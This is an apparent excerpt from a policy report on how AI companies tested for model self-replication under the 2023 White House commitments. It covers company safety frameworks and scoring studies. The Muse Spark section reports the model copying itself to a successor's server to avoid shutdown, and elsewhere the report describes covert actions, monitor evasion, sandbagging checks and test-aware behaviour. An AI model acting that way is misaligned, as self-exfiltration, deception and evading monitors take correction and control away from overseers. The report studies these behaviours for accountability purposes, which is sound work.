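Anthropic rewrote its policy again in February 2026. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) reports that the new version removed the unconditional promise to stop development if models outpaced the company's ability to make them safe. Anthropic replaced the promise with a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and left itself discretion over whether to continue. The replication threshold had force in 2023 because of the promise to pause, so restoring the threshold would no longer have the same effect unless Anthropic also restored that promise.

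Anthropic now relies more on publishing its reasoning. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026 has a long section on "Risk Reports", covering their contents, when the company may redact them and how outsiders review them. An appendix contains notes on the ASLs, around which Anthropic built the original policy. On its Transparency Hub page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic (2026) states that it publishes these reports every three to six months and that they include threat models, the precautions in force and an overall judgement of the risk. The reports could give readers much more than the one-line verdict of 2023 if the redactions don't remove the useful parts.

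The same page lists the risks for which Anthropic had thresholds in July 2026: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development in important fields such as AI. Anthropic mentioned "autonomous capabilities" separately, among several other subjects it studies, including child safety and election integrity. Self-replication doesn't appear on the page by name.

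Since 2023, Anthropic has stopped singling out self-replication, the ability named in commitment one, and has given the general danger behind it a more prominent name. Under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements, Anthropic assesses the risks of "AI sabotage and loss of control". A reader looking for self-replication in Anthropic's documents therefore has to search under other headings like this one.

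Anthropic has continued to research replication. Its October 2026 study of household devices gave success rates, hardware costs and the number of devices reached, but the experiments used open-weight models, most of them from other companies. The study gave much more detail on whether a Qwen model can install itself on a TV box than Anthropic gave in 2023 on whether Claude could set up a copy of itself.

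### The commitments page

In March 2025, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its Transparency Hub, the part of its website that tracks its progress on such promises. These included promises to share information about AI risks and to do research on bias, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Another set of White House commitments, on sexual abuse images, stayed up.

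The timing looked suspicious because President Trump had recently revoked Biden's executive order on AI and several technology companies had removed language about diversity from their websites. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the deletion "isn't a change in substance," that the company was working on a fix, and that it continued to follow the commitments.

The page's later history supports him. In a version dated 28 August 2025, Anthropic (2025) listed the White House commitments fourth among eight sets of promises. If the company had wanted to drop them quietly, it would have had little reason to put them back seven months into Trump's term. Someone could still have removed them on purpose in March and reversed the decision after the complaints.

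An archived copy of the page in which Anthropic (2024) lists the same eight sets isn't reliable evidence of the wording before the deletion. The copy is dated 19 November 2024 but mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025. Someone therefore edited the text after the stated date, and the copy could come from before or after the deletion.

On the restored page, Anthropic named the promises it considered relevant to each topic. For its risk assessments, which include red-teaming, it cited a G7 code of conduct and two sets of promises from the Seoul summit. It didn't cite the White House commitments there, even though the first of them is about red-teaming. They appeared only in the list at the end.

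The version of 23 July 2026 follows the same pattern. Anthropic had added references to newer commitments, such as those from the New Delhi summit and the Trusted Tech Alliance, but none of the topics cites the 2023 White House commitments. The omission isn't a sign that Anthropic had withdrawn from them, since in 2025 it also left them out of the topics while still listing them at the end. The page doesn't show what the company did about the self-replication item in particular.

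The table sets out how each company's treatment of self-replication changed.

| Year | Company | What it reported or changed | What followed from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | ARC found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at replication; no score | From December, no further development of a model scoring above "high" |
| 2023 | Anthropic | A model similar to Claude 2 was below the 50% threshold; no score | A pause in training until ASL-3 security was ready |
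| 2024 | Anthropic | A checkpoint for autonomous capabilities replaced the threshold | More evaluation and faster work on safeguards |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Replication became a research category | Not among the three tracked categories |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Thresholds covered weapons and automated AI research | No threshold for replication |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Thresholds also covered misaligned systems; "loss of control" appeared in its legal framework | No unconditional pause |

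## What Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the later signatories reported

In April 2026, Meta reported that its model Muse Spark had often copied itself to another server in a test by an outside group. Meta gave no success rate and left the result out of its risk rating. Google's 2025 rules and Microsoft's 2026 rules cover models that undermine human control. Both companies set firm limits for weapons and hacking but not for this danger. Several other signatories mainly build products on other companies' models, so they have little to test under the self-replication item.

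### Google's changing framework

The Frontier Safety Framework of Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, defines "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model's abilities could pose a severe risk and call for stronger safeguards. The first version, from May 2024, covered autonomy as a separate area alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Google DeepMind introduced its self-proliferation tasks the same year.

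Google replaced that version in February 2025. AGORA's summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, no longer lists autonomy and describes the framework as covering misuse and "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves as its developers want while pursuing a different aim. The change came four months after Anthropic dropped its replication threshold and two months before OpenAI moved replication to its research categories.

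Testing for deceptive alignment is a poor substitute for testing for self-replication, since a deceptive model might be unable to rent a server and an obedient one might copy itself because a criminal told it to. In the new version, Google DeepMind (2025) did address part of the problem by recommending a security level for each critical capability, to show where it most needed to prevent the removal of a model's weights.

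Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, extended the framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations" (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model running on a server outside Google's control would fit that description. But the company called its levels for this danger exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and didn't connect them to explicit criteria for what risk it would accept. Most of the framework's other levels, including those for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, do form part of such criteria.

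The same difference appears in Google's reporting on a particular model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four main areas of risk: weapons, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation. It takes an "exploratory approach" to misalignment, and neither autonomy nor self-replication is a separate area. Google could have tested self-replication under one of the other headings, but readers can't tell from the list where to look for the results, as they can for cyberattacks.

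Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack, Google merged the last two into one area. It also added "Tracked Capability Levels", which require the company to assess and reduce a risk before a model reaches the critical level. Earlier action would be valuable for self-replication, because a model may not need the skills of a leading researcher to replicate itself. Google also raised its security standard to deal with insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, but did so for misuse risks.

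Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) compared Meta's own model with a newer Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and others on tests that Google DeepMind had designed. In one set of 11 challenges, each model had to discover and get round unexplained obstacles, such as disabled tools, in a simulated computer system. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed seven, as did three rivals. Gemini also beat the human threshold on three of four challenges that involved getting past a monitor, compared with one for GPT-5.5 and none for Claude Opus 4.8. A model trying to spread would need both skills, but the tests measure evasion, not whether Gemini could set up a copy of itself.

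### Muse Spark's copying test

Meta's first safety framework, from 2025, had no section on loss of control. The Fudan researchers had already claimed, in December 2024, that Llama, whose weights Meta let the public download, could copy itself. When Meta replaced the framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in 2026, it described loss of control as "a new section" alongside chemical and biological risks and cybersecurity.

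With Muse Spark, Meta instead kept the weights to itself and at first offered the model only through its Meta AI assistant. Before launch, it had Apollo Research, an outside organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, test how the model acted under pressure. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes a test of "instrumental self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its weights to another server as a means to some other goal.

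Apollo gave Muse Spark a goal and strongly prompted the model to achieve it. Muse Spark then found company messages showing that the goal conflicted with the company's priorities. It also learned that the company was going to shut it down and replace it with a successor, which was already running on a server Muse Spark could reach. Muse Spark "often copied itself to the new server" and replaced the successor.

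This is close to what the self-replication item describes. An independent tester examined a new model, which by Meta's account copied itself without being explicitly told to. But the scenario left out most of what makes replication hard. Muse Spark had a server available, so it didn't have to rent or break into a computer, and there was no realistic monitoring. Meta doesn't say whether a working copy ran on the new server. In AISI's terms, the test covered a simplified version of obtaining weights and part of replicating onto compute, but not obtaining resources or persistence.

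Meta rated the model's loss-of-control risk "moderate or lower", but considered the available methods for this kind of test "insufficiently robust" to inform that rating. It put the copying result in a section on "emerging outcomes" and said it was sharing it to help build up evidence. The rating depended mainly on whether Meta could trust its pre-release tests and whether automated monitors could catch the model misbehaving after release. For example, Meta checked whether Muse Spark would deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, and whether it could complete a hidden task while a monitor watched. A model could do well on all of these checks and still copy itself when it had the chance.

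Meta had good reasons for caution. Apollo found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any model it had examined before. When Meta asked directly whether a task was a test, Muse Spark correctly identified 66% of loss-of-control tests, compared with 33% of chemical and biological ones. A model that recognises an artificial scenario might copy itself because it treats the exercise as a game, or hold back because it is being watched. The rate of copying in the test could therefore be higher or lower than in ordinary use.

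These are reasons to leave the result out of a rating, but they don't explain why Meta withheld the success rate. In the same report, Meta published Apollo's figures for "covert actions", in which a model conceals or misrepresents what it is doing. The average was 8%, and the figure for impossible coding tasks was 30%. Meta noted Apollo's warning that awareness of testing made such results hard to interpret, but wrote that it was still important to report them to track changes between models. The same reasoning applies to copying. Publishing the success rate would not have helped a criminal, and it would have shown readers whether "often" meant 30% of attempts or 90%.

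The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Muse Spark was less inclined to harmful actions than other leading models on PropensityBench, a test that pressures models to use simulated tools for dangerous actions in 5,874 scenarios. The test covers self-proliferation, cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical security. This overall result could hide a bad score on self-proliferation, so it doesn't contradict Apollo's finding. The two tests also create different kinds of pressure, and a model may resist a tempting tool but still copy itself when strongly instructed to protect a goal.

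### What changed in Muse Spark 1.1

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, ten weeks after it published the first report. It also began offering the model through an API to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. That made self-replication a more practical concern, since a model needs tools to reach another computer. Yet Meta's loss-of-control chapter no longer included the section on emerging outcomes, where the copying result had appeared. Apollo may have repeated the test without Meta publishing the result, so readers can't tell whether the new model still copies itself.

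The table compares what Meta published about each model.

| Subject | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Refused 98.0% of requests in one biology test; "high risk" before safeguards | Refused 97.7%; "high risk" before safeguards |
| Hacking | Solved 65.4% of challenges in Cybench, a standard test, with one attempt at each; "moderate or lower" risk | Solved 92.9%; Meta could not rule out "high risk" before safeguards |
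| Automated AI research | Beat the best published human results on 5 of 20 tasks, though not reliably | Beat them on 7 of 20, though not reliably |
| Copying itself | "Often"; no rate and no effect on the rating | No result in the loss-of-control chapter |

For weapons and hacking, Meta reported scores to a tenth of a percentage point, compared them with rivals' scores and described the safeguards it had added. These subjects have established tests that several companies use, which makes precise reporting easier. But Meta wrote that Muse Spark "often" copied itself, so Apollo must have counted how many times it did.

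Meta also tested autonomy, meaning a model's ability to do long, unsupervised technical work. It set thresholds to show when a model might be gaining the skills to automate AI research. On one set of 42 software problems that take a person more than an hour, the threshold was about 50%. Muse Spark scored 42.9%, and Muse Spark 1.1 solved 24 of the problems (57%) at least once. Because Muse Spark 1.1 crossed the threshold, Meta ran further tests and concluded that the model still couldn't sustain research by itself. Meta had described no such follow-up for a model that often copied itself. Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically raise a model's risk rating, because Meta treats thresholds as a reference for its judgement.

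There is some evidence that Muse Spark 1.1 is less likely than its predecessor to protect itself. The Agentic Misalignment test gives a model the chance to do something harmful to achieve its goal or avoid replacement. The first Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases, and version 1.1 did so in 1.1%. However, Muse Spark 1.1's output mentioned being tested in about 79% of runs, and its behaviour in those runs differed significantly from the others, so some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising the test. The test also measures a model's inclination to cause harm rather than its capacity to self-replicate, which is what the self-replication item covers, and Muse Spark 1.1 is better at hacking than its predecessor.

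Such large changes within a few months make it risky to apply an old result to a new model. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, on another model in the family, covers only selected tests from the earlier set, though it does address loss of control. On 2 September 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, its fourth Muse Spark model in five months, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). A company that releases models this quickly will be tempted to repeat only the tests its framework requires, and Meta's copying test was not among those that determined its rating.

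### Microsoft's levels of autonomy

Microsoft tracked autonomy as a separate risk. Its first *Frontier Governance Framework*, from February 2025, covered weapons, offensive cyber operations and "advanced autonomy". Microsoft listed the same three risks in its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, through which companies report how they follow a G7 code of conduct. It defined advanced autonomy as the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research.

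The February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides advanced autonomy into four levels:

| Level | What the model can do alone | What Microsoft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, such as software jobs that take a person under an hour | Normal company rules |
| Medium | Tasks worth a few hours of human work, with human help when something complex goes wrong | Normal company rules |
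| High | A range of tasks worth several days of human work, or most coding at expert level | Further review and safeguards |
| Critical | All the work of AI research and development, at a fraction of the human cost | Further review and safeguards |

Microsoft's autonomy levels measure how much work a model can do, so they could miss self-replication. Suppose a model can rent a server, install its weights and start a copy, a job that would take a skilled person three hours. If the model can't manage longer tasks, it might be rated medium, and Microsoft could release it under its normal rules. Microsoft defined the levels for weapons and hacking more specifically, by the harm a model would help someone do.

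In 2026 Microsoft added loss of control to the risks it tracks, defining it as a model's ability to undermine human control so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. Microsoft didn't mention self-replication by name, but it would fall under this category because a model that copied itself to someone else's server could become impossible to shut down. Microsoft set no levels for this risk and wrote that it was still researching how to test for it before release and how much of it to accept.

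Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment of a model if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce, a step that commitment one never required. This is one of the framework's strongest promises, but it is weaker for self-replication because Microsoft published no risk levels for that capability. For biological weapons, an outsider could compare a test result with the published levels and argue that Microsoft should have paused.

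Microsoft's method of choosing models for close examination could also miss some that can self-replicate. Microsoft first runs general tests of abilities such as reasoning, planning and software engineering, and repeats them during development and at least every six months. Only models that show leading capabilities go on to a deeper assessment of the tracked dangers. This saves effort on weak models, but self-replication may not require a leading model. A Microsoft model as small as the Qwen one that copied itself in Palisade Research's tests might never reach the deeper assessment. Microsoft says it wants to replace the general tests with more direct ones as these improve.

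The deeper assessment is more demanding than anything in commitment one. Testers must try to bring out a model's full ability, for instance by training it further for the task, giving it better tools or having several copies work together. They must also record their assumptions and any doubts about the test. Outside experts take part where Microsoft considers it appropriate, though sometimes they only review the company's own tests. Microsoft also promises to publish relevant results and each model's risk classification, with the usual exception for dangerous or commercially sensitive details. The framework sets out only procedures, so it doesn't show how any Microsoft model performed on a replication test.

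Microsoft traces the framework to the Seoul summit commitments, which it and 15 other companies made in May 2024. The framework is good evidence that Microsoft takes autonomy seriously, but weak evidence that the White House's self-replication item was the reason.

### Companies that use other developers' models

The White House asked all 16 signatories to make essentially the same promises, although they do very different work. Wang and colleagues criticised this approach, arguing that a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that largely doesn't develop models. They recommended that governments write commitments for particular companies or for particular layers of the AI supply chain.

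Their argument applies equally to self-replication. Suppose a company builds a sales assistant on a model accessed through another developer's API. The company doesn't have the weights, so it can't test whether the model could copy them, and it usually can't remove the model's safety training to see what the model could do without it. The company could test whether the assistant starts extra sessions of itself, but the developer could shut them all down. The developer is in a much better position to run a meaningful test.

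The September 2023 wording makes the item even less useful for such a company because the baseline for a new model is the company's own best model. A company that has produced no model has no baseline, and one that releases only products built on other developers' models may never trigger the promise. The condition that tests be relevant to a model's capabilities may also rule the item out for a company such as Stability AI, best known for image generators.

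Inflection signed the July text, so it had no duty to test a chatbot weaker than GPT-4 for self-replication. A missing replication result therefore wouldn't show that Inflection had broken its promise, or even that it had run no test. Wang and colleagues noted that companies promised to publish what they had done only in commitment six, and that some may have kept information private for security reasons or because they had shared it with a government and weren't free to release it.

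Companies that use other developers' models can still affect the risk, because they decide which tools an AI system can use, which passwords it holds and which computers it can reach. A sales assistant that can only read a product catalogue can't install anything, but the same model with a company credit card and access to a cloud account might be able to. Meta recommends that developers who use Muse Spark 1.1 limit its tools, isolate the environment it runs in and filter what it sends out. This advice is meant to stop attackers from hijacking the model with hidden instructions, but the same measures would make it harder for the model to move files to another server. A promise to take such precautions would have suited companies that use other developers' models better than a promise to test for self-replication.

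A company may also retrain another developer's model, which could give the model abilities that the developer never tested. Microsoft applies its framework to such a model if Microsoft's retraining uses more than a third of the computing power the developer used to build it. When Microsoft doesn't know the original amount, it assumes 10²⁵ operations, so the rule applies above about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The rule divides responsibility clearly, but the threshold is high. Anthropic's 2023 policy put the cost of removing a model's safety training at under 1% of the original training cost, so a company could change a model's behaviour a great deal while staying far below Microsoft's threshold.

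Amazon develops its own models, such as Titan, and also sells computing power and access to other companies' models. It has the same duty as OpenAI or Google to test any new model of its own that is powerful enough to be in scope. Anthropic is the natural tester of the Anthropic models that Amazon hosts.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are also cloud providers, so they could monitor the servers they rent out for self-replicating models, which most developers can't do. They could look for accounts that an AI system seems to have opened without a person behind it, or for servers that repeatedly install the same model and then order more servers. The commitments don't ask for this monitoring, although they do ask the companies to test whether their own models can copy themselves.

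## What outside assessments of compliance found

The main academic study found that, by the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published enough to show that their red-teaming covered every risk in commitment one. The other 14 signatories had not necessarily ignored self-replication, because leaving out any one of the five risks was enough to lose credit. But the study found no sign of self-replication testing at Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, and Meta told a journalist that it didn't specifically test for it.

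### How the study scored companies

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they called indicators, such as whether a company red-teams its models internally and whether it takes steps to protect children. They answered all 30 for each of the 16 signatories, which produced 480 scores. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses didn't count.

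The researchers first collected each company's main documents, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for any they had missed. Two of the four authors scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. All four discussed the remaining 117 until they settled on a score for each.

Wang and colleagues described the agreement between the two scorers as substantial, but it was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Companies earned slightly more than half of the available points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attributed many of the disagreements to the ambiguous wording of the commitments, so a different pair of careful readers might have given some companies noticeably different totals.

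OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (both 66.7%). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues doubted that the extra two months explained this gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. They thought it more likely that the commitments suited the first group's businesses better.

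The overall average was 53.3%, though Wang and colleagues put it at 54% in the conference version of the paper, and the abstract on the proceedings' website gives 52%. Some of the variation probably comes from Palantir, whose total is 36.7% in one part of the paper and 47% in another. The difference is three points for protecting model weights, which the detailed scores give Palantir by default because it doesn't develop leading models. None of these discrepancies affects the scores for red-teaming.

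Three indicators dealt with red-teaming. Seven companies earned the point for internal red-teaming and eight for external red-teaming, but only two earned the point for covering all the listed risks. The external point was fairly easy to get, as Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI received it for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a 2023 event that several signatories joined. The coverage point was much harder to get because it required "full coverage" of all five risks.

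### Why 14 companies missed the coverage point

Wang and colleagues found no relevant evidence for seven of the 14 companies (Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI). Scale AI had helped red-team GPT-4 and built a test of dangerous knowledge, but the researchers didn't count work on other developers' models.

Amazon and Meta had both described red-teaming for several kinds of harm, but the researchers found no evidence that either had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. They didn't give Microsoft the point because PyRIT, its red-teaming toolkit, didn't cover "the risk of model autonomy and self-replication". They didn't give Google the point because its report on Gemini didn't cover tool use, though they didn't criticize its work on self-replication. Nvidia had said too little about weapons and cyber capabilities. IBM and Inflection didn't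 cover every risk, but the researchers didn't specify which ones were missing.

The evidence against Amazon, Meta and Microsoft was thin. For Meta, the researchers cited a document the company had prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, more than a year before the cut-off. For Amazon, they cited a document about Titan Text Premier, although they had chosen the newer Nova models as Amazon's flagship. Microsoft's toolkit shows what its testers could easily check for, but they may also have used other methods. In all three cases, the researchers saw no published sign of a test, which does not show that the companies ran none.

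The researchers also held every company to the July list of risks, without the September exception for risks that aren't relevant to a model. The exception would suit Adobe and Stability AI, whose flagship models in the study, Firefly Image 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, were image generators. The companies also acknowledged in the introduction to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) that risk management should depend on what each system can do.

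Wang and colleagues scored watermarking more leniently than self-replication. A company whose flagship model didn't produce sound or images automatically got all four points for watermarking, which helped make it the highest-scoring of the eight commitments. If they had treated self-replication the same way, they would have excused the image-generation companies from that part of the test. Adobe and Stability AI would still have missed the coverage point, because the researchers found no evidence that they covered the other risks either.

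### Scoring each risk separately

A company that thoroughly tested for four of the five risks would get the same zero as one that tested for none. The result of two companies out of 16 therefore does not measure how many tested for self-replication. The reasons Wang and colleagues gave for their scores provide more detail on this.

The table below splits the coverage indicator into its five risks for the seven companies that signed in July 2023. "Yes" means the researchers credited the company with testing for that risk, under this indicator or another. "No" means they reported a lack of evidence of such testing. "Unclear" means their explanations don't show which applies.

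| Company | Weapons | Cyber | Tool use | Self-replication | Societal risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Inflection | Yes, but still expanding | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

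This is more generous than the study's own method because it counts any test the researchers mentioned, even if the company didn't call it red-teaming. Microsoft has a "no" for weapons because the researchers commented that the company's report on Phi-4, the model they chose as its flagship, gave no results in that area.

Six of the seven companies get some credit on weapons risks, but only two do on self-replication and one on tool use. Self-replication and tool use were also two of the risks the White House described least fully in commitment one. Companies may have neglected them because the text gave so little guidance, or because weapons tests were easier to design and more useful for reassuring the public, but the scores don't show which.

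The study's findings suggest that between two and six of the 16 companies had published evidence of testing for self-replication. OpenAI and Anthropic had done so, while the position of Google, IBM, Inflection and Nvidia is unclear. Google is the most likely of these four to belong in the count, since Google DeepMind introduced its self-proliferation tasks in 2024. The researchers chose Gemini 1.0, announced in December 2023, as Google's flagship model, so they could easily have missed tests of later models.

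### How secure the two passes are

Wang and colleagues didn't mention self-replication when explaining why they gave Anthropic the coverage point. They wrote that the company had described red-teaming in the areas of national security, trust and safety, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Under a different indicator, on the reporting of safety evaluations, they credited Anthropic with publishing results on "autonomous replication and adaption" for Claude 3.5, although that evidence was most relevant to the coverage point.

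Tool use is a bigger problem for this score. Google lost the coverage point because it hadn't shown that its red-teaming covered tool use, but the reasons given for Anthropic's point include no evidence of such testing either. Anthropic may have done it, and the researchers may have seen evidence that they didn't record. But judging by their published reasons, they seem to have held Google to a stricter standard.

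This judgement also put Anthropic second overall, with 24 points to Google's 23. The two would have tied if Google had received the coverage point or Anthropic hadn't.

OpenAI's pass has a clearer basis. The researchers wrote that the system card for its o1 model gave full details of outside red-teaming on all the listed risks. But they scored only whether such testing had taken place, not its quality. A company that let a model try one replication task once, without a scaffold or further training, could get the same point as one that spent months trying to bring out the model's full ability.

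OpenAI had faced criticism for hurried testing. According to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, OpenAI squeezed its internal tests of GPT-4o, an earlier model than o1, into one week. A whistleblower told the Post, "We basically failed at the process". This shows how a company could cover every subject on a list and still do the work poorly, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI tested o1 badly.

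Both companies had worked with ARC before the commitments, so their scores may reflect existing practices. Wang and colleagues wanted companies to report whether the commitments had changed what they did.

### Meta's reply and the one-year reviews

In a Transformer article published a year after the commitments, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, said that most companies were technically meeting most of their promises, though often weakly. The article reported that Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test their models for abilities such as self-replication. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company didn't specifically test for self-replication but did assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be seen as a precursor. The article includes no reply from Microsoft.

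Meta had a point that hacking and self-replication overlap, since a model that was very bad at hacking would have failed Palisade Research's copying test. But a model can also copy itself without hacking, as Muse Spark later did. Commitment one lists cyber capabilities and self-replication separately, so a test of cyber capabilities can't count as attention to self-replication unless a company explains why a model that fails at hacking also couldn't copy itself.

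The reply considerably strengthens Wang and colleagues' finding about Meta. They had inferred a lack of testing from the company's documents, and the company then confirmed it, at least for mid-2024. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft has made a comparable admission, so the case against them still depends on what they hadn't published.

Grant Fergusson of EPIC told Transformer that even where companies claimed to have red-teamed thoroughly, "we don't actually know the results of their red teaming". He thought the companies had adopted the outward signs of responsible development but had done little to follow through.

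In July 2024, MIT Technology Review published a one-year review by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä. She asked the first seven signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all except Inflection replied. Outside researchers commented on the answers. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* summarises her verdict as "welcome progress, with big caveats". Companies had done more red-teaming and watermarking, but it wasn't clear what the commitments had changed.

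Wang and colleagues wrote that their findings largely agreed with Heikkilä's. The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. A journalist can learn about work a company hasn't published, but has to rely on a short answer the company wrote to make itself look good. Researchers who use only public documents may miss private tests, though readers can check their reasoning. The conclusion is much safer where both methods reveal the same gap, as they do for Meta and self-replication.

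Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan, took a harsher view of the first year. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, she said companies had adopted some good practices for their own products but were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance or protecting rights. She wanted regulation. Her criticism was general and didn't concern replication tests.

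### High scores that don't measure self-replication

An earlier review shows that an overall score can reveal little about one risk. In autumn 2023, the UK government published 42 recommended practices for developers of advanced AI, and leading companies released their safety policies on the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues formed a group of 15 researchers to compare the policies with the practices. They gave each company two points for each practice it met, one if it might have met it and none if it failed. At least two people checked every score.

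| Company | Share of UK practices met, 2023 | Share of White House indicators met, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 80% |
| Google (Google DeepMind in 2023) | 75% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 73% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 83% |
| Amazon | 58% | 67% |
| Meta | 48% | 67% |

The same four companies lead in both columns, which suggests that the two groups of researchers measured something real, such as how much a company publishes about safety. The groups used different questions and scoring methods, so the columns aren't fully comparable, and Meta's higher figure in 2024 isn't evidence that it improved.

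Microsoft scored at least 73% both times, even though Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it tested for self-replication. The coverage indicator is worth one of 30 points, so a company that ignored self-replication would lose at most 3.3 percentage points. In the 2023 review, such a company might have lost nothing, since Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues didn't mention self-replication or autonomy in their findings.

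The review touched on self-replication indirectly. Anthropic did well on "responsible capability scaling" because it was the only company that had published such a policy. Microsoft lost points because it simply referred to a policy that OpenAI was still writing. Anthropic's policy contained its replication threshold, but the review gave points for having a policy, whatever dangers it covered.

*Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, criticises the same exercise on different grounds. It calls most of the government's requests "fine asks" but argues that company policies left out some key priorities altogether. If so, even a perfect score on the 42 practices would not have been enough.

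In December 2025, METR updated its comparison of companies' safety policies, which describes the policies without scoring them. It counted 12 companies with published policies, and eight of those companies had signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. IBM and Inflection weren't on METR's list, although Wang and colleagues include both among the companies that signed the May 2024 Seoul commitments, which required such a policy.

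METR's count is a better guide to which companies have promised to look for severe dangers than to which ones test for self-replication. For instance, it doesn't show that Anthropic and OpenAI had both given replication a lower priority by then.

### Commitments that outsiders could check

Most of these problems come from the lack of any system for monitoring the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company had reached it. Companies could also publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they had done to fulfill each promise.

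Such a report on self-replication could be short. A company could name the model and version it tested, say who ran the test, describe in general terms what counted as a copy, and give the number of successes and attempts. If it ran no test, it could say so and explain why. A company that makes image models might need only one sentence. With such reports from Google and Inflection, a reader could have settled their unclear entries in a few minutes.

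Wang and colleagues accepted that companies may need to keep some security details private, but argued that they could probably disclose more without harming their security or finances. For almost every indicator, at least one company had already published enough to earn the point, which is good evidence that the others could have done the same.

Letting companies judge their own compliance didn't work well. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public releases. Salesforce cited a reward programme for people who find security flaws, without saying whether it covered the company's AI systems. The commitments were vague enough to allow both the companies' readings and the researchers', so neither company necessarily meant to mislead.

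Stein-Perlman similarly argued in a post for AI Lab Watch that when a company decides on a useful safety measure, it should announce the measure and, where relevant, show that it is carrying it out. Publicity makes the company more likely to follow through. It can also put pressure on rivals, who may find it awkward to say nothing when another company publishes its replication results.

Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic's page on voluntary commitments as a model because it listed the company's promises and matched them to actions. But the August 2025 version didn't link the White House commitments to any of those actions, so readers couldn't use it to check compliance with the self-replication item.

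Chris Painter of METR told Transformer that the world couldn't rely on voluntary testing indefinitely and would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". Better reporting would let outsiders see whether a company had run a test, but it wouldn't let them repeat the test or stop a release if the model passed.

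## How later US executive texts and binding laws treated self-replication

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to report self-replication test results to the government, but only under a temporary clause, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Later federal texts focus on hacking and weapons. The EU's AI Act comes closest to the 2023 wording, repeating it almost exactly, while California's law covers the broader danger of a model evading its developer's control.

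### A temporary clause in Executive Order 14110

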